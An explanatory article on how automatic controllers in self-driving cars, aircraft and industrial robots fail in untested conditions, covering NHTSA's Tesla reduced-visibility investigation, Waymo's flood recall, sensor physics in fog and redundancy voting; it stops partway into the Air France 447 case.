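# Safety failures of AI and automatic control in cars, aircraft and industrial machines under untested conditions

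## What is an automatic controller, and when is a condition untested?

An automatic controller is the software and hardware that turn sensor readings into movements of a machine. Controllers hold airliners at their chosen altitude, move the arms of factory robots and, in several cities, drive taxis with nobody at the wheel. Engineers test a controller before it goes into service, but they can try only a limited number of situations. Over years of service, the machine meets situations they did not try, such as freezing fog, a sensor that sends wrong numbers, or a lorry lying on its side across a motorway. Some of the resulting failures have killed people, and engineers and regulators disagree about how much anyone can know about such failures in advance.

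Engineers either write a controller's rules by hand, as formulas and program code, or fit part of the controller to data. In the second method, a training program runs a neural network (a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights) on many examples and changes the weights until the outputs match those in the examples. A part made this way is called a learned component. Both kinds of controller have caused accidents, but a crash caused by hand-written code is weak evidence about neural networks, so it helps to check which kind was involved in each accident.

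### One braking decision

Suppose a child steps out from behind a parked van in front of a driverless taxi travelling at 30 mph. To brake, the controller must go through sensing, perception, prediction, planning and actuation, a loop it repeats many times a second. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes this sequence as the classical design of a self-driving car.

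Sensing produces raw measurements. Cameras record colour and texture, radar measures how fast things are approaching, and lidar, a scanner that times reflected laser pulses, measures shape and distance. At this stage, the child appears in the data as a patch of pixels and a scatter of laser points. Most of this stage is physics and conventional signal processing.

Perception turns the measurements into something like "pedestrian, 20 metres ahead, moving left to right". This step nearly always uses a neural network, because nobody has written rules that describe what a pedestrian looks like from every angle and in all kinds of clothing. Prediction then forecasts where the pedestrian will be over the next few seconds, usually also with a learned model.

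Planning picks a path and a speed, and designs differ most at this step. Older cars relied on hand-written rules. Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in the United States, uses one learned model both to predict what other road users will do and to generate the taxi's own path, according to its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A separate layer of software then checks that path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) explains that this layer also uses AI, but checks each path against fixed limits from physics and traffic law. In the last step, actuation, a control program converts the planned slowdown into brake pressure. In the classical design, engineers can write this program by hand because the mechanics of a brake are well understood.

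A mistake early in the loop affects the later stages. At 30 mph the taxi covers about 13 metres a second, and hard braking on a dry road takes roughly another 13 metres. If perception needs an extra half-second to recognise the child, the taxi travels nearly 7 metres further before planning can respond, and even flawless planning and braking cannot recover that distance. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) describes a similar case in which a misclassified traffic light leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision.

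Some companies no longer use separate steps. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, version 12 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (2024) replaced thousands of lines of hand-written code with a single network that takes in camera images and operates the vehicle's controls. Waymo objects that it is hard to find out why such an "end-to-end" system made a bad decision. Waymo competes with Tesla and so has an interest in making this objection, but Kapse reports the same difficulty. The two companies' systems also differ less than their marketing implies. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Waymo's taxis now carry a large model for images and text, of the kind Tesla describes, alongside a faster module that fuses the sensor data.

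### Autopilots and factory robots

An airliner's autopilot runs a much shorter loop. Its instruments deliver numbers such as altitude, airspeed and pitch angle, so it has no need to recognise anything in a picture. An engineer has written a control law, which is a formula from those numbers to a movement of the control surfaces. A much simplified one for holding altitude is:

nose-up command = K₁ × (chosen altitude − measured altitude) − K₂ × (rate of climb)

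The K₁ term raises the nose when the aircraft is too low, and the K₂ term eases it down again before the aircraft overshoots. Engineers choose the two constants from a mathematical model and can predict how the aircraft will respond. The formula does not check whether the measured altitude is correct.

Aviation regulators have built their methods around designs of this sort. In its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) explains that conventional methods assume a designer who can explain every aspect of the system and trace each detail back to a requirement for the whole aircraft. A neural network cannot be traced this way, because none of its thousands of weights corresponds to a requirement. The FAA names one partial exception already in its standards, ACAS X. This system warns pilots of approaching aircraft and uses risk models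 produced by machine learning.

*Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (Emami, Castaldi and colleagues, 2026) describes a NASA and Boeing programme that tested learned flight controllers on a modified F-15B fighter from 1999 to 2009. In its later flights, a neural network continually adjusted its own weights in the air to correct a conventional control law, and the team compared the aircraft's behaviour with and without the network. The network improved pitch control under structural damage. With faulty control surfaces, the results ranged from a slight improvement to occasional rolling oscillations, which the pilot's own corrections contributed to. The network was meant to handle unexpected flight and fault conditions, but Emami and colleagues list unpredictable behaviour in those conditions among the programme's lessons.

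A factory robot is more like the autopilot than the taxi. *Focusing on High-End Precision Manufacturing*, from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), gives the ISO definition as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator". In practice, this is usually an arm that repeats programmed positions while a control law for each joint corrects small errors. Many such arms cannot detect people, so the factory keeps people away with a fence, or with a light beam that cuts the power when somebody breaks it. This is changing. In *AI in Robotics*, the IFR expects wide adoption of AI in robots over the next five to ten years.

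### Operating domain, levels and safe state

An automatic controller's operating domain is the set of roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which it is approved to run. Engineers call this the operational design domain. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), from SAE International, the engineers' association whose vocabulary the car industry uses, gives the example of a vehicle that may drive only on one military base, in daylight, at up to 25 mph. The limits of a domain can be harder to identify than in this example, because rain can start within a minute and lane markings fade and reappear. The controller itself therefore has to determine when a change is bad enough to count as leaving the domain.

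SAE International also sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, of which Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. At Level 2 the system steers and brakes, while a human driver must watch the road and be ready to correct it at any moment. SAE International still counts that person as the driver if they stop paying attention. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a Level 2 system despite its name. People in the industry often call Level 2 driver assistance, but SAE International calls it partial driving automation and keeps "driver assistance" for Level 1, where the system steers or controls the speed but not both. At Level 4 an automated driving system does all the driving within its operating domain, and nobody in the car has to be ready to take over. The levels describe who is responsible for what, not how capable the system is, so a Level 2 system may well cope with more kinds of road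 than a Level 4 one.

When something goes wrong at Level 2, the human driver must deal with the problem, whereas a Level 4 car must bring itself to a safe state, a condition of acceptably low risk for a machine that cannot continue. The car industry calls this a minimal risk condition. SAE International gives the example of a car that switches on its hazard lights, pulls onto the shoulder, parks and calls for help. If the failure is severe, the car may only be able to stop in its lane, which is not very safe on a fast road. A robot arm can usually stop where it is, but an aircraft in flight cannot, so its autopilot generally hands control back to the pilots.

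### When the data in use differ from the training data

Learned components have a further boundary, which nobody draws on a map. Training chooses the weights w that make the average error small over the collected examples:

(1/n) × Σ error(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is an input such as a camera image, yᵢ the right answer, f_w the network, and n the number of examples. The sum leaves out inputs that nobody collected, and rare inputs have little effect on it. If one training image in 10,000 shows fog, failing on every foggy image adds only 0.01 percentage points to the network's overall error rate. A difference between the training data and the data the network receives in use is called a distribution shift.

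A condition can be within the operating domain but rare in the training data. For example, a company may approve its taxis for light fog but have very little fog in its data. Nebot and Berrio Perez concede that networks trained to imitate human drivers can struggle with cases that are sparse or absent in the data, partly because humans react inconsistently in odd situations. They also argue that today's large driving models cope better with novelty because they were trained on a far wider range of situations, and that a later training stage can add rare events from the fleet and from simulation. This narrows the gap between the data and the operating domain, but a person or program still has to come up with the rare events.

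### Three sources of danger

Dangerous behaviour can begin with a broken part, such as a dead radar unit or a sticking brake caliper. It can also begin with an error in the program or in the specification, the document that lays down what the program should do. For example, a programmer might mix up two units, or the specification might leave out an uncommon road sign, so that the car has no response to it. Or it can begin without either fault, when a system works as built but is inadequate for the situation. In July 2026 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, was investigating whether Tesla's Level 2 system fails to detect when glare, fog or dust degrades its view, and fails to warn the driver. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) lists nine crashes and does not allege that a camera was broken.

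Broken parts and program errors need different remedies. A second radar unit helps when the first one fails, but a second computer running the same program repeats the same error. Self-diagnosis catches many broken parts, but it finds no fault when every part is working within its limits.

An inadequate system also needs an outside condition to make it dangerous. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022) calls this a triggering condition in its road-vehicle standard ISO 21448. In the standard's example, an emergency braking system with working brakes mistakes a harmless road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway.

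The three sources overlap. ISO groups gaps in the specification with inadequate performance, leaves programming errors and broken parts to another standard, and acknowledges that the inadequacies could also be considered faults. Failures in learned components are even harder to classify. No document lists what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, so when a network misses one, the choice between calling that an error in the specification and a limit of the technology can be arbitrary.

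### Known or unknown, safe or unsafe

ISO 21448 also classifies every situation a car might meet by whether the developers know about it and whether the car responds safely. The examples in the grid are illustrations.

| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | A red light on a dry street at noon. The car has stopped at thousands of them in tests. | A pedestrian in a dinosaur costume. Nobody thought of testing this, but the car gives way as it would to anyone on foot. |
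| **Unsafe** | Low sun directly behind a traffic light hides its colour from the camera. The developers know this and have not yet fixed it. | A lorry carries traffic lights to a building site. Perception reports live signals, and the car behind brakes on the motorway. |

Whether a situation is "safe" here depends on the car, so the same fog may be safe for a car that slows down and unsafe for one that does not. Strictly, the example at the bottom right no longer belongs there, because a situation becomes known once somebody writes it down. Engineers try to shrink that cell by finding such situations, and *What is SOTIF*, from the simulation software maker Ansys, describes this as the priority. After finding one, developers still have to change the car, or narrow its operating domain to exclude the situation. Because they can never list the situations that remain unknown, *Automotive Industry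 Insights*, from the car industry standards body ASAM, states the goal in terms of probability, saying that the car should be sufficiently unlikely to meet an unknown situation that is unsafe.

### What "untested" can mean

A developer can know about a condition without having tested it. For example, a developer may know that hail exists but never have driven a car through it. Hail would then be a new condition, which is what most people imagine when they hear the word "untested".

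New combinations of familiar conditions are far more common. A team may have tested its car in rain, at night and at roadworks, but never at roadworks on a rainy night, when wet tarmac reflects the warning lamps and hides the temporary lane markings. Ten properties of a scene, each with five possible values, give 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million, and real streets vary in more than ten ways.

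In the third meaning, a familiar condition becomes untested because the software has changed. When an engineer edits hand-written code, colleagues can see which lines changed and reason about what those lines affect. But retraining a neural network can change any of its weights at once, so a new version that handles fog better may handle something else worse. Software engineers call this kind of decline a regression. Tesla uses the word often in its internal documents, and NHTSA has asked the company to define it.

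After a software fix, even an ordinary situation counts as untested until somebody has tested the new version in it. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a report by US accident investigators at the NTSB, describes how a Waymo taxi passed a stopped school bus in Austin on a clear, dry morning in January 2026, a month after the company had reported a software recall. A remote assistant, a human elsewhere who advises the car without steering it, had given the car a wrong answer, so the incident doesn't prove that the new software made anything worse.

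The FAA wants safety evidence for each new version of a learned component in an aircraft, and accepts that this will limit how often makers can update it. A controller that keeps learning in service, as the F-15B's network did, never has a finished version to test. The FAA still treats the safety of such systems as a research topic.

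## How do fog, glare and floods defeat self-driving cars?

Weather is a common source of untested conditions and can lead to a crash in three ways. Fog may hide a stopped lorry from the car's sensors. The controller may not detect that its sensors have become unreliable, so it keeps its speed and warns nobody. Or the controller may detect the hazard in time but respond wrongly. Better sensors help find a hidden lorry, but they cannot correct a wrong decision about a hazard the car has already detected.

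In 2026 NHTSA was dealing with Teslas that had crashed in glare, fog and dust, often without giving the driver a useful warning. It was also dealing with a Waymo taxi that had detected floodwater but still drove into it.

### What weather does to cameras, lidar and radar

Fog consists of water droplets that scatter light. Some of the light travelling from a lorry to a camera never arrives, and the droplets also scatter daylight into the camera, which lays a grey veil over the image. The contrast between the lorry and its background shrinks with distance, in proportion to

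exp(−aR)

Here R is the distance in metres and a is the attenuation coefficient, which measures how much light each metre of fog removes. Meteorologists commonly define visibility as the distance at which this factor falls to 5%, so visibility is roughly 3/a. When visibility is 60 m, a is 0.05 per metre, and an object 30 m away keeps about 22% of its contrast.

Lidar suffers more, because its laser pulse has to cross the fog twice. The share of the light that survives the round trip is

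exp(−2aR)

In the same fog, 5% of the light survives the trip to an object 30 m away and back, but only 0.25% survives if the object is 60 m away. In clear air with 10 km of visibility, about 96% would survive the trip to 60 m and back.

The returning light also weakens with the square of the distance, even in clear air. With both effects, a lidar that can barely detect an object at 200 m in clear air would detect it at about 35 m in this fog. Making the laser ten times as powerful would extend that to about 50 m, because the loss in fog grows exponentially with distance. Both figures are somewhat high, since droplets close to the car also reflect pulses, causing the lidar to register points where there is nothing solid.

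Radar works much better in fog. Car radars use waves about 4 mm long, hundreds of times the size of a fog droplet, and dense fog weakens their signal by only a few per cent over 100 m. But radar gives a coarse picture. Many conventional units separate objects mainly by their speed, so a stopped lorry can be hard to tell from a bridge, a road sign or a drain cover. Designers have therefore often made the software discount stationary objects, even though stopped vehicles are the objects that matter most in fog. Newer imaging radars reduce the problem by measuring height and direction more finely.

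Low sun can saturate a camera's pixels. Each pixel collects light until it is full, and any brighter light gives the same reading. If glare fills the pixels where a car ahead would appear, the image contains no trace of that car, and software cannot restore it. A shorter exposure preserves detail in the bright area but darkens everything else.

| | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fog** | Contrast fades with distance | Range falls steeply, and droplets produce false points | Little loss |
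| **Rain** | Drops on the lens blur the image, and wet roads mirror lamps | Wet surfaces deflect pulses, and spray can look solid | Some loss in heavy rain |
| **Snow** | Flakes hide objects, and lying snow hides lane markings | Flakes produce false points, and snowbanks change the shape of the road | Little loss in dry snow, but slush on the cover can block it |
| **Dust** | Much like fog, but a cloud can arrive within a second | Much like fog | Little loss |
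| **Low sun** | Pixels fill up and detail disappears | Some background noise | No effect |

A car can overcome some of these conditions itself. NHTSA's examples are wipers for general rain, headlights for darkness and exposure compensation for some bright lights. Its Tesla investigation concerns the conditions that a car cannot overcome.

### How fast is safe in fog?

A car can drive safely in fog if it can stop within the distance at which it can detect an obstacle. For a speed v, a reaction time t and a braking deceleration b, the stopping distance is

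v × t + v² / (2b)

Suppose the car detects a stationary lorry at 60 m, takes 0.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s². Setting the stopping distance to 60 m gives v² + 6v − 720 = 0, so the highest safe speed is 24 m/s, or about 54 mph. At that speed, the car travels 12 m while reacting and 48 m while braking.

From 70 mph the same car needs about 97 m to stop. In this fog, it would hit the lorry at about 47 mph.

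The answer depends heavily on the assumptions. The next table keeps visibility at 60 m and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Highest safe speed |
|---|---|
| None | 24 m/s (54 mph) |
| A wet road reduces braking to 4 m/s² | 20 m/s (45 mph) |
| A human has to react, and takes 2 seconds | 17 m/s (39 mph) |
| Perception needs 20% contrast, so it detects the lorry at 32 m | 17 m/s (38 mph) |

Visibility is the greatest distance at which a person can make out an object. A neural network may need a clearer image than a person does, and its makers have to measure how much clearer. In its July 2026 letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked for the distances at which the system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. With those distances, one could calculate a safe speed for each condition.

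A controller can slow down for fog only if it detects the fog. A car whose software estimates visibility at 200 m when it is actually 60 m will keep driving at 70 mph.

### Why a network stays confident on a bad image

Many neural networks report a probability with each answer, and it is tempting to treat a high probability as a sign that the image was good enough. The usual formula explains why that fails. The network calculates a score z for each possible answer and converts the scores into probabilities:

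probability of answer i = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose a network must label part of an image as either "vehicle" or "empty road". If "empty road" scores 5 and "vehicle" scores 1, the network reports an empty road with 98% probability. This probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so if fog lowers both by half a point, it stays at 98%.

Fog can raise an image-recognition network's confidence in a wrong answer. The network recognises a vehicle partly from its edges, which fog removes, so the score for "vehicle" may fall while smooth grey pixels still resemble an empty road. The probabilities must add up to 100% across the available answers, and these don't include one such as "cannot tell" unless engineers have added it.

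Some networks draw a box around each object they detect and give each box a confidence value. An object that the network misses gets no box, so there is no low confidence value to signal a possible error. If the planning software treats the space between boxes as free, it will treat the space occupied by a missed lorry as clear road.

Training on foggy and sunlit images makes these errors rarer, at least in weather that resembles the training images. Developers can also add a separate check on image quality, which is one way to detect unfamiliar input. Tesla added such a check, and NHTSA's investigation is largely about whether it works.

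### The investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla announced in May 2021 that it would remove the forward radar from its Model 3 and Model Y and rely on cameras, an approach it calls Tesla Vision. Along with this change, it developed a degradation detection system, software meant to warn the driver when the cameras' view became too poor. Tesla sent the software to new and existing cars as an update.

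The warning matters because Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a Level 2 system, which depends on the driver to step in. A driver may see the fog and still not know that the software no longer detects the car in front.

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla with FSD engaged struck and killed a pedestrian. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024, under a standing order that requires manufacturers to report certain crashes involving automation. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the degradation detection system. The timing suggests that the report or the work behind it prompted the update, though NHTSA gives only the dates.

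NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of an estimated 2.4 million vehicles on 17 October 2024. It had four reports of crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, of which one was fatal and another caused an injury (*FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, 2024). NHTSA first described the problem broadly, as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By 2026 its description was more specific: a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver in time. Under the newer wording, a camera's inability to see through fog is not in itself the alleged defect.

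The count had risen to nine crashes by 18 March 2026, with one death and one other injury. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) closed the preliminary stage and reported that, in the crashes reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed additional crashes in similar surroundings, in which FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it. So while the perception software missed the vehicle, the software that should have detected the poor view either failed to do so or warned too late. At 70 mph, a warning one second before impact leaves the driver 31 m in which to react.

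Tesla concluded that its updated degradation detection system, had the cars carried it, may have affected three of the nine incidents. Even at face value, this is a weak result, because affecting an incident does not necessarily mean preventing it, and Tesla's analysis identified no such effect in the other six. NHTSA also did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

The count of nine crashes may be incomplete. Tesla told investigators that limits in its internal data and labelling kept it from uniformly identifying and analysing crashes with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period. Calculating a crash rate would also require the number of miles driven in fog and glare, which is missing.

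NHTSA opened an engineering analysis of about 3.2 million Tesla vehicles on the day it closed the preliminary stage. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains that the agency must take this step before it can seek a recall. NHTSA said it was concerned about both the original and updated versions of the degradation detection system, and it added six recent incidents for analysis.

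### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

NHTSA followed up on 2 July 2026 with a letter containing 24 requests. One concerns an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had already handed over. The agency considers it particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of camera-only perception and asked for the related emails, test records and safety assessments. The title is suggestive, but the document is not public, and the title alone does not show what Tesla's engineers had measured.

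In 2024 Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA also asked Tesla why it did this and requested any tests of how the change affected drivers. A quieter alert could make sense if the old one went off so often that drivers ignored it, but it could also make a real warning easier to miss, especially for a distracted driver.

The agency also asked for the sizes of the training, validation and test datasets for two pieces of software, Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker, and for the number of examples showing fog, glare or dust. These questions imply that at least part of the degradation detection system is learned. If so, the network that detects vehicles and the one that assesses visibility could both make errors in a kind of haze that was missing from their training data.

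Any such detector needs a threshold for raising an alarm. A low threshold makes the car warn or slow on many harmless sunny evenings, but raising it makes the car miss more dangerous ones. NHTSA asked Tesla how many correct alarms, false alarms and misses its chosen threshold produced. The agency separately asked what Tesla had done since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes had made the system miss more real hazards.

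On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla described a breakthrough for handling glare called "direct photon-counting", which it said eliminates the degradation. Judging by the name, the network seems to work from the camera chip's raw brightness readings instead of a processed picture. Raw readings keep detail that ordinary processing throws away, but they cannot recover detail from a pixel saturated by bright light or remove fog or dust from the air. NHTSA asked which cars and software versions have the feature, and whether it would have improved detection in each crash.

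In the letter, NHTSA also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. Tesla said that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Musk, replying to a post about its problems in fog, rain and direct sunlight, said it "can operate in all conditions". NHTSA is concerned that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that the system could not handle the conditions, or that they were responsible for intervening.

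Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to answer or face civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day. As of early December 2026, there was no known recall, closure of the case or published reply. The defect therefore remains an allegation, supported by nine crashes and Tesla's partial analysis of them.

FSD also changed a great deal during the period. The fatal crash happened before the general release of version 12, which uses a single end-to-end network. Perception was learned both before and after that change, so the case is good evidence of how learned perception can fail in glare and fog. It is weaker evidence about the driving decisions of Tesla's current software.

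### Waymo's floods

On 20 April 2026, a Waymo taxi with nobody aboard came to a flooded section of a road in San Antonio with a 40 mph limit. The car, which like Waymo's other taxis carried cameras, lidar and radar, identified the water as potentially too deep to cross, but it only slowed down and kept going. Transport Topics' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service in 5 Cities Over Flood Risk* reports that the flood swept the car into a creek. Nobody was hurt.

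Four days later, Waymo decided to issue a recall. Its notice to the regulator, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), covers 3,791 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. According to Waymo, the cars may slow but not stop on higher-speed roads after detecting a flooded lane that they may be unable to cross. Waymo left the space for the cause blank, so outsiders cannot tell whether a learned planner kept the car going, a hand-written rule set the wrong threshold, or the two interacted badly.

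Floods defeat self-driving cars partly because detecting water is much easier than measuring its depth. A camera records only the surface. Water absorbs or deflects much of the infrared light from a typical car lidar, and radar does not reach the road beneath. A car could estimate the depth from how far the water reaches up a kerb or another vehicle, or by comparing the water level with a stored map of the road's height, but both methods need clues that may be missing in a storm. The German news agency dpa reported in The Star's *Waymo's self-driving cars are getting stuck in floods* (2026) that Waymo's software struggles to judge depth.

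A decision under this uncertainty should weigh the two possible mistakes. If p is the probability that the water is too deep, stopping is the better choice when

p × cost of driving into deep water > (1 − p) × cost of stopping needlessly

If driving into deep water is 500 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should stop whenever the probability that the water is too deep exceeds about 0.2%. By that standard, driving on after classing a flood as potentially impassable looks like a plain error. A needless stop is more dangerous on a fast road, where another driver may hit the stationary taxi. This might explain why the defect concerned higher-speed roads, though Waymo has not said so.

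The same calculation implies many stops for harmless puddles. Wilkins's *Busy Roadways Clogged as Waymo Becomes Stumped by Small Puddle* reports that one taxi in Austin blocked a busy road because of a small pool of water. Making a car more cautious about floods without improving its estimate of depth will cause more blockages like this.

### The interim fix, and the floods that followed

On the day of the San Antonio incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to keep its cars off higher-speed roads at times and places with an elevated risk of flooding. Waymo owns the whole fleet, so it could apply these limits to every car at once. The limits make a car less likely to encounter a flood but don't improve how it responds to one.

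Another empty Waymo had become stranded in floodwater in San Antonio earlier in April, Texas Public Radio (2026) reports. In Phoenix, taxis had got stuck in floodwater with passengers aboard, including during a September storm, according to Government Technology.

In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA acknowledged the recall on 11 May and told Waymo that it still had to describe a remedy in an amended report. Nine days later, more than two inches of rain fell on Atlanta during the afternoon rush hour, and an empty Waymo drove onto a flooded road and got stuck. Semafor's *Waymo suspends services in six US cities after flooding* (2026) reports that footage showed a car in water almost up to its headlights.

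The Atlanta flood exposed a weakness in the interim limits. Waymo monitors National Weather Service alerts to guide its plans, but the car reached the flooded road before any flash flood alert, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Suspends Service in Atlanta as Robotaxis Stumped by Floods* (2026). Limits based on weather alerts can't protect a car that reaches floodwater before the alert comes. The car then depends on its own sensors and decisions, and Waymo was still working on the software for those.

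During the storm, a videographer for the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (AJC) spent two and a half hours on a 20-minute commute in a taxi that got stuck three times (AJC, *Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). Waymo said that only one vehicle in Atlanta needed recovery and that "a handful" of others had been delayed (AJC, *Waymo resumes robotaxi service in Atlanta after flash flood pause*, 2026). The company suspended service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities (Miami Herald, *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*).

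Flooding disrupted Waymo's service again on 18 November 2026, this time in San Francisco. *Waymo Blocks Traffic on Flooded Oak Street* (Barmann, 2026) reports that a taxi stopped in front of water spouting from manhole covers on Oak Street and blocked one of the few passable lanes. A second car was disabled elsewhere in the city. Waymo had tracked the storm in advance and reduced its fleet, then paused the service at around 11 a.m., according to an entry in a register of AI incidents, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (The Machine Record, 2026).

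Stopping in front of the water on Oak Street was much safer than driving into it, but the car was still in other people's way, and a taxi stopped in a flood could block an ambulance. It is unclear whether new software made the car stop. In early December, seven months after NHTSA had asked for an amended recall report with a final remedy, none appeared to be public.

### Cameras alone, or several kinds of sensor?

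Tesla's crashes have intensified an old dispute about whether self-driving cars can rely on cameras alone. Supporters of camera-only driving point out that people drive with their eyes, and that roads, signs and brake lights are designed for human sight. They also make practical arguments about cost, data and conflicts between sensors.

A self-driving car's radar may report an obstacle while its camera shows an empty road. If the car brakes whenever either sensor reports an obstacle, it responds to the false alarms of both. If the camera gave one false alarm every 10,000 miles and the radar gave nine, the car would brake needlessly about ten times in that distance, and a sudden stop on a motorway can cause a crash. This problem is worst with older radars, which often could not tell a bridge from a stopped car. If the car brakes only when both sensors agree, it misses every obstacle that either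 one misses. Designers can instead train a neural network to decide how much to rely on each sensor in different conditions, but they need enough examples from fog and glare to train it.

Cameras are cheap enough to fit to every car a company sells, which gives the company a huge fleet to learn from. NHTSA's estimate of 3.2 million Teslas with FSD is more than 800 times the number of cars in Waymo's flood recall. Tesla has said that its global fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 200 million miles a day. In 2026, Waymo put its driverless total since it began at just over 200 million miles. People drive most of Tesla's miles, but those miles still include a great deal of unusual weather.

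The investigation weakens this argument about data. A large fleet helps with rare events only if the company can find and label them, and Tesla told NHTSA that it could not identify even crashes uniformly. Even a billion miles of video also cannot teach a network to detect a lorry in pixels that sunlight has saturated.

Using several kinds of sensor can help because they work in different conditions. Radar works through fog and dust that blind a camera, and lidar measures shape in darkness and keeps working in low sun. If a camera misses one stopped vehicle in 50 and a radar misses one in 20, a car that can act on either would miss only one in 1,000, provided that the misses are independent. But weather often causes different sensors to fail together. Fog weakens both cameras and lidar, so adding lidar to a camera helps less in fog than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. Engineers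 call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause disables several supposedly independent parts. Radar is the more useful addition in fog because it fails for different reasons.

Some evidence also suggests that people at Tesla saw the value of radar. Its engineers reportedly warned that rain and sunlight could blind the cameras, and Musk overruled them. He later conceded in a private message that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said no radar at the time was good enough. These claims are second-hand, from 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese technology outlet's summary of reporting by the American site Electrek. If the message is genuine, Musk objected to the radars then on the market. Better ones have since become common.

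Advocates of radar have the stronger case on the physics of fog, dust and glare, but it is harder to say how many crashes radar would prevent. NHTSA has not established that it would have avoided any of the nine Tesla crashes, and a conventional radar might have ignored a stationary vehicle in some of them. Waymo's car had cameras, radar and lidar, and still drove into a flood it had detected.

Comparing the safety of cars with and without radar fairly would require crash rates per mile for both in the same weather. NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage by driving mode and vehicle model, but not by weather, so even a complete reply would not be enough to calculate the crash rate in fog.

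## What happens when an aircraft's sensors give false readings?

A faulty aircraft sensor can send a precise but wrong number, which can be worse than the too little information a car's camera gets in fog or glare. Between 2008 and 2019, such readings contributed to four fatal crashes and to serious injuries to 12 people on another flight. In 2025, a flight computer pitched an airliner down, although nobody has reported a faulty sensor in that case.

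The controllers in all these cases were conventional software, not neural networks. The accidents are still relevant because they show automation acting on inputs its designers did not expect, and because investigators could examine them in unusual detail. One of the crashed aircraft had a recorder that stored 1,300 different measurements.

### Three sensors and a vote

A control law uses whatever reading it receives, even a false one. Designers therefore install several sensors for the same quantity, called redundancy, and have the software compare their readings. With two sensors, the software can detect a disagreement but can't determine which sensor is wrong. With three, it can take a vote, commonly by using the median, or middle, value.

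The table uses illustrative figures to show how this works for the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. Small vanes on the fuselage measure this angle.

| | Sensor 1 | Sensor 2 | Sensor 3 | True angle | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **All working** | 4° | 4° | 4° | 4° | 4° |
| **One wrong** | 50° | 4° | 4° | 4° | 4° |
| **Two stuck at an old value** | 4° | 4° | 14° | 14° | 4° |
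| **All three stuck** | 4° | 4° | 4° | 14° | 4° |

Taking the median of three sensor readings gives a correct value when one sensor is wildly wrong. If two sensors stick at the same wrong value, the median is wrong too, and the software may reject the only correct sensor as faulty.

How much a vote helps therefore depends on how often two sensors fail together. Suppose each of the three has a probability p of 1 in 100,000 of failing in any given hour. Three different pairs could fail, so if the failures are independent, the probability of losing two sensors in the same hour is about

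3 × p² = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰

or 3 in 10 billion. Now suppose that 5% of failures have a cause that disables all the sensors at once, such as ice or a mistake in maintenance. The probability of a common-cause failure is

0.05 × p = 5 × 10⁻⁷

or 5 in 10 million, which is more than 1,600 times as high. In 28 million hours of flying, the first figure implies less than a 1% chance of even one double failure. The second implies about 14 of them.

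Better sensors of the same kind are a weak remedy. Making each one ten times as reliable reduces the independent figure a hundredfold, but the common-cause figure only tenfold. Adding a fourth identical sensor barely changes the common-cause figure. Combining sensors that use different designs or physical principles helps more, as with radar and cameras, which fog affects differently. The 5% used here is an assumption, and it is the hardest number to estimate in a real design.

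### Air France 447: ice in the speed probes

Air France flight 447 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people aboard. The aircraft, an Airbus A330, had three Pitot probes, forward-facing tubes that measure the pressure of the oncoming air. Each fed a separate computer. From this pressure, Pt, and the pressure of the surrounding air, Ps, the computer calculates the Mach number, which is the speed as a fraction of the speed of sound:

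M = √(5 × [(Pt/Ps)^(2/7) − 1])

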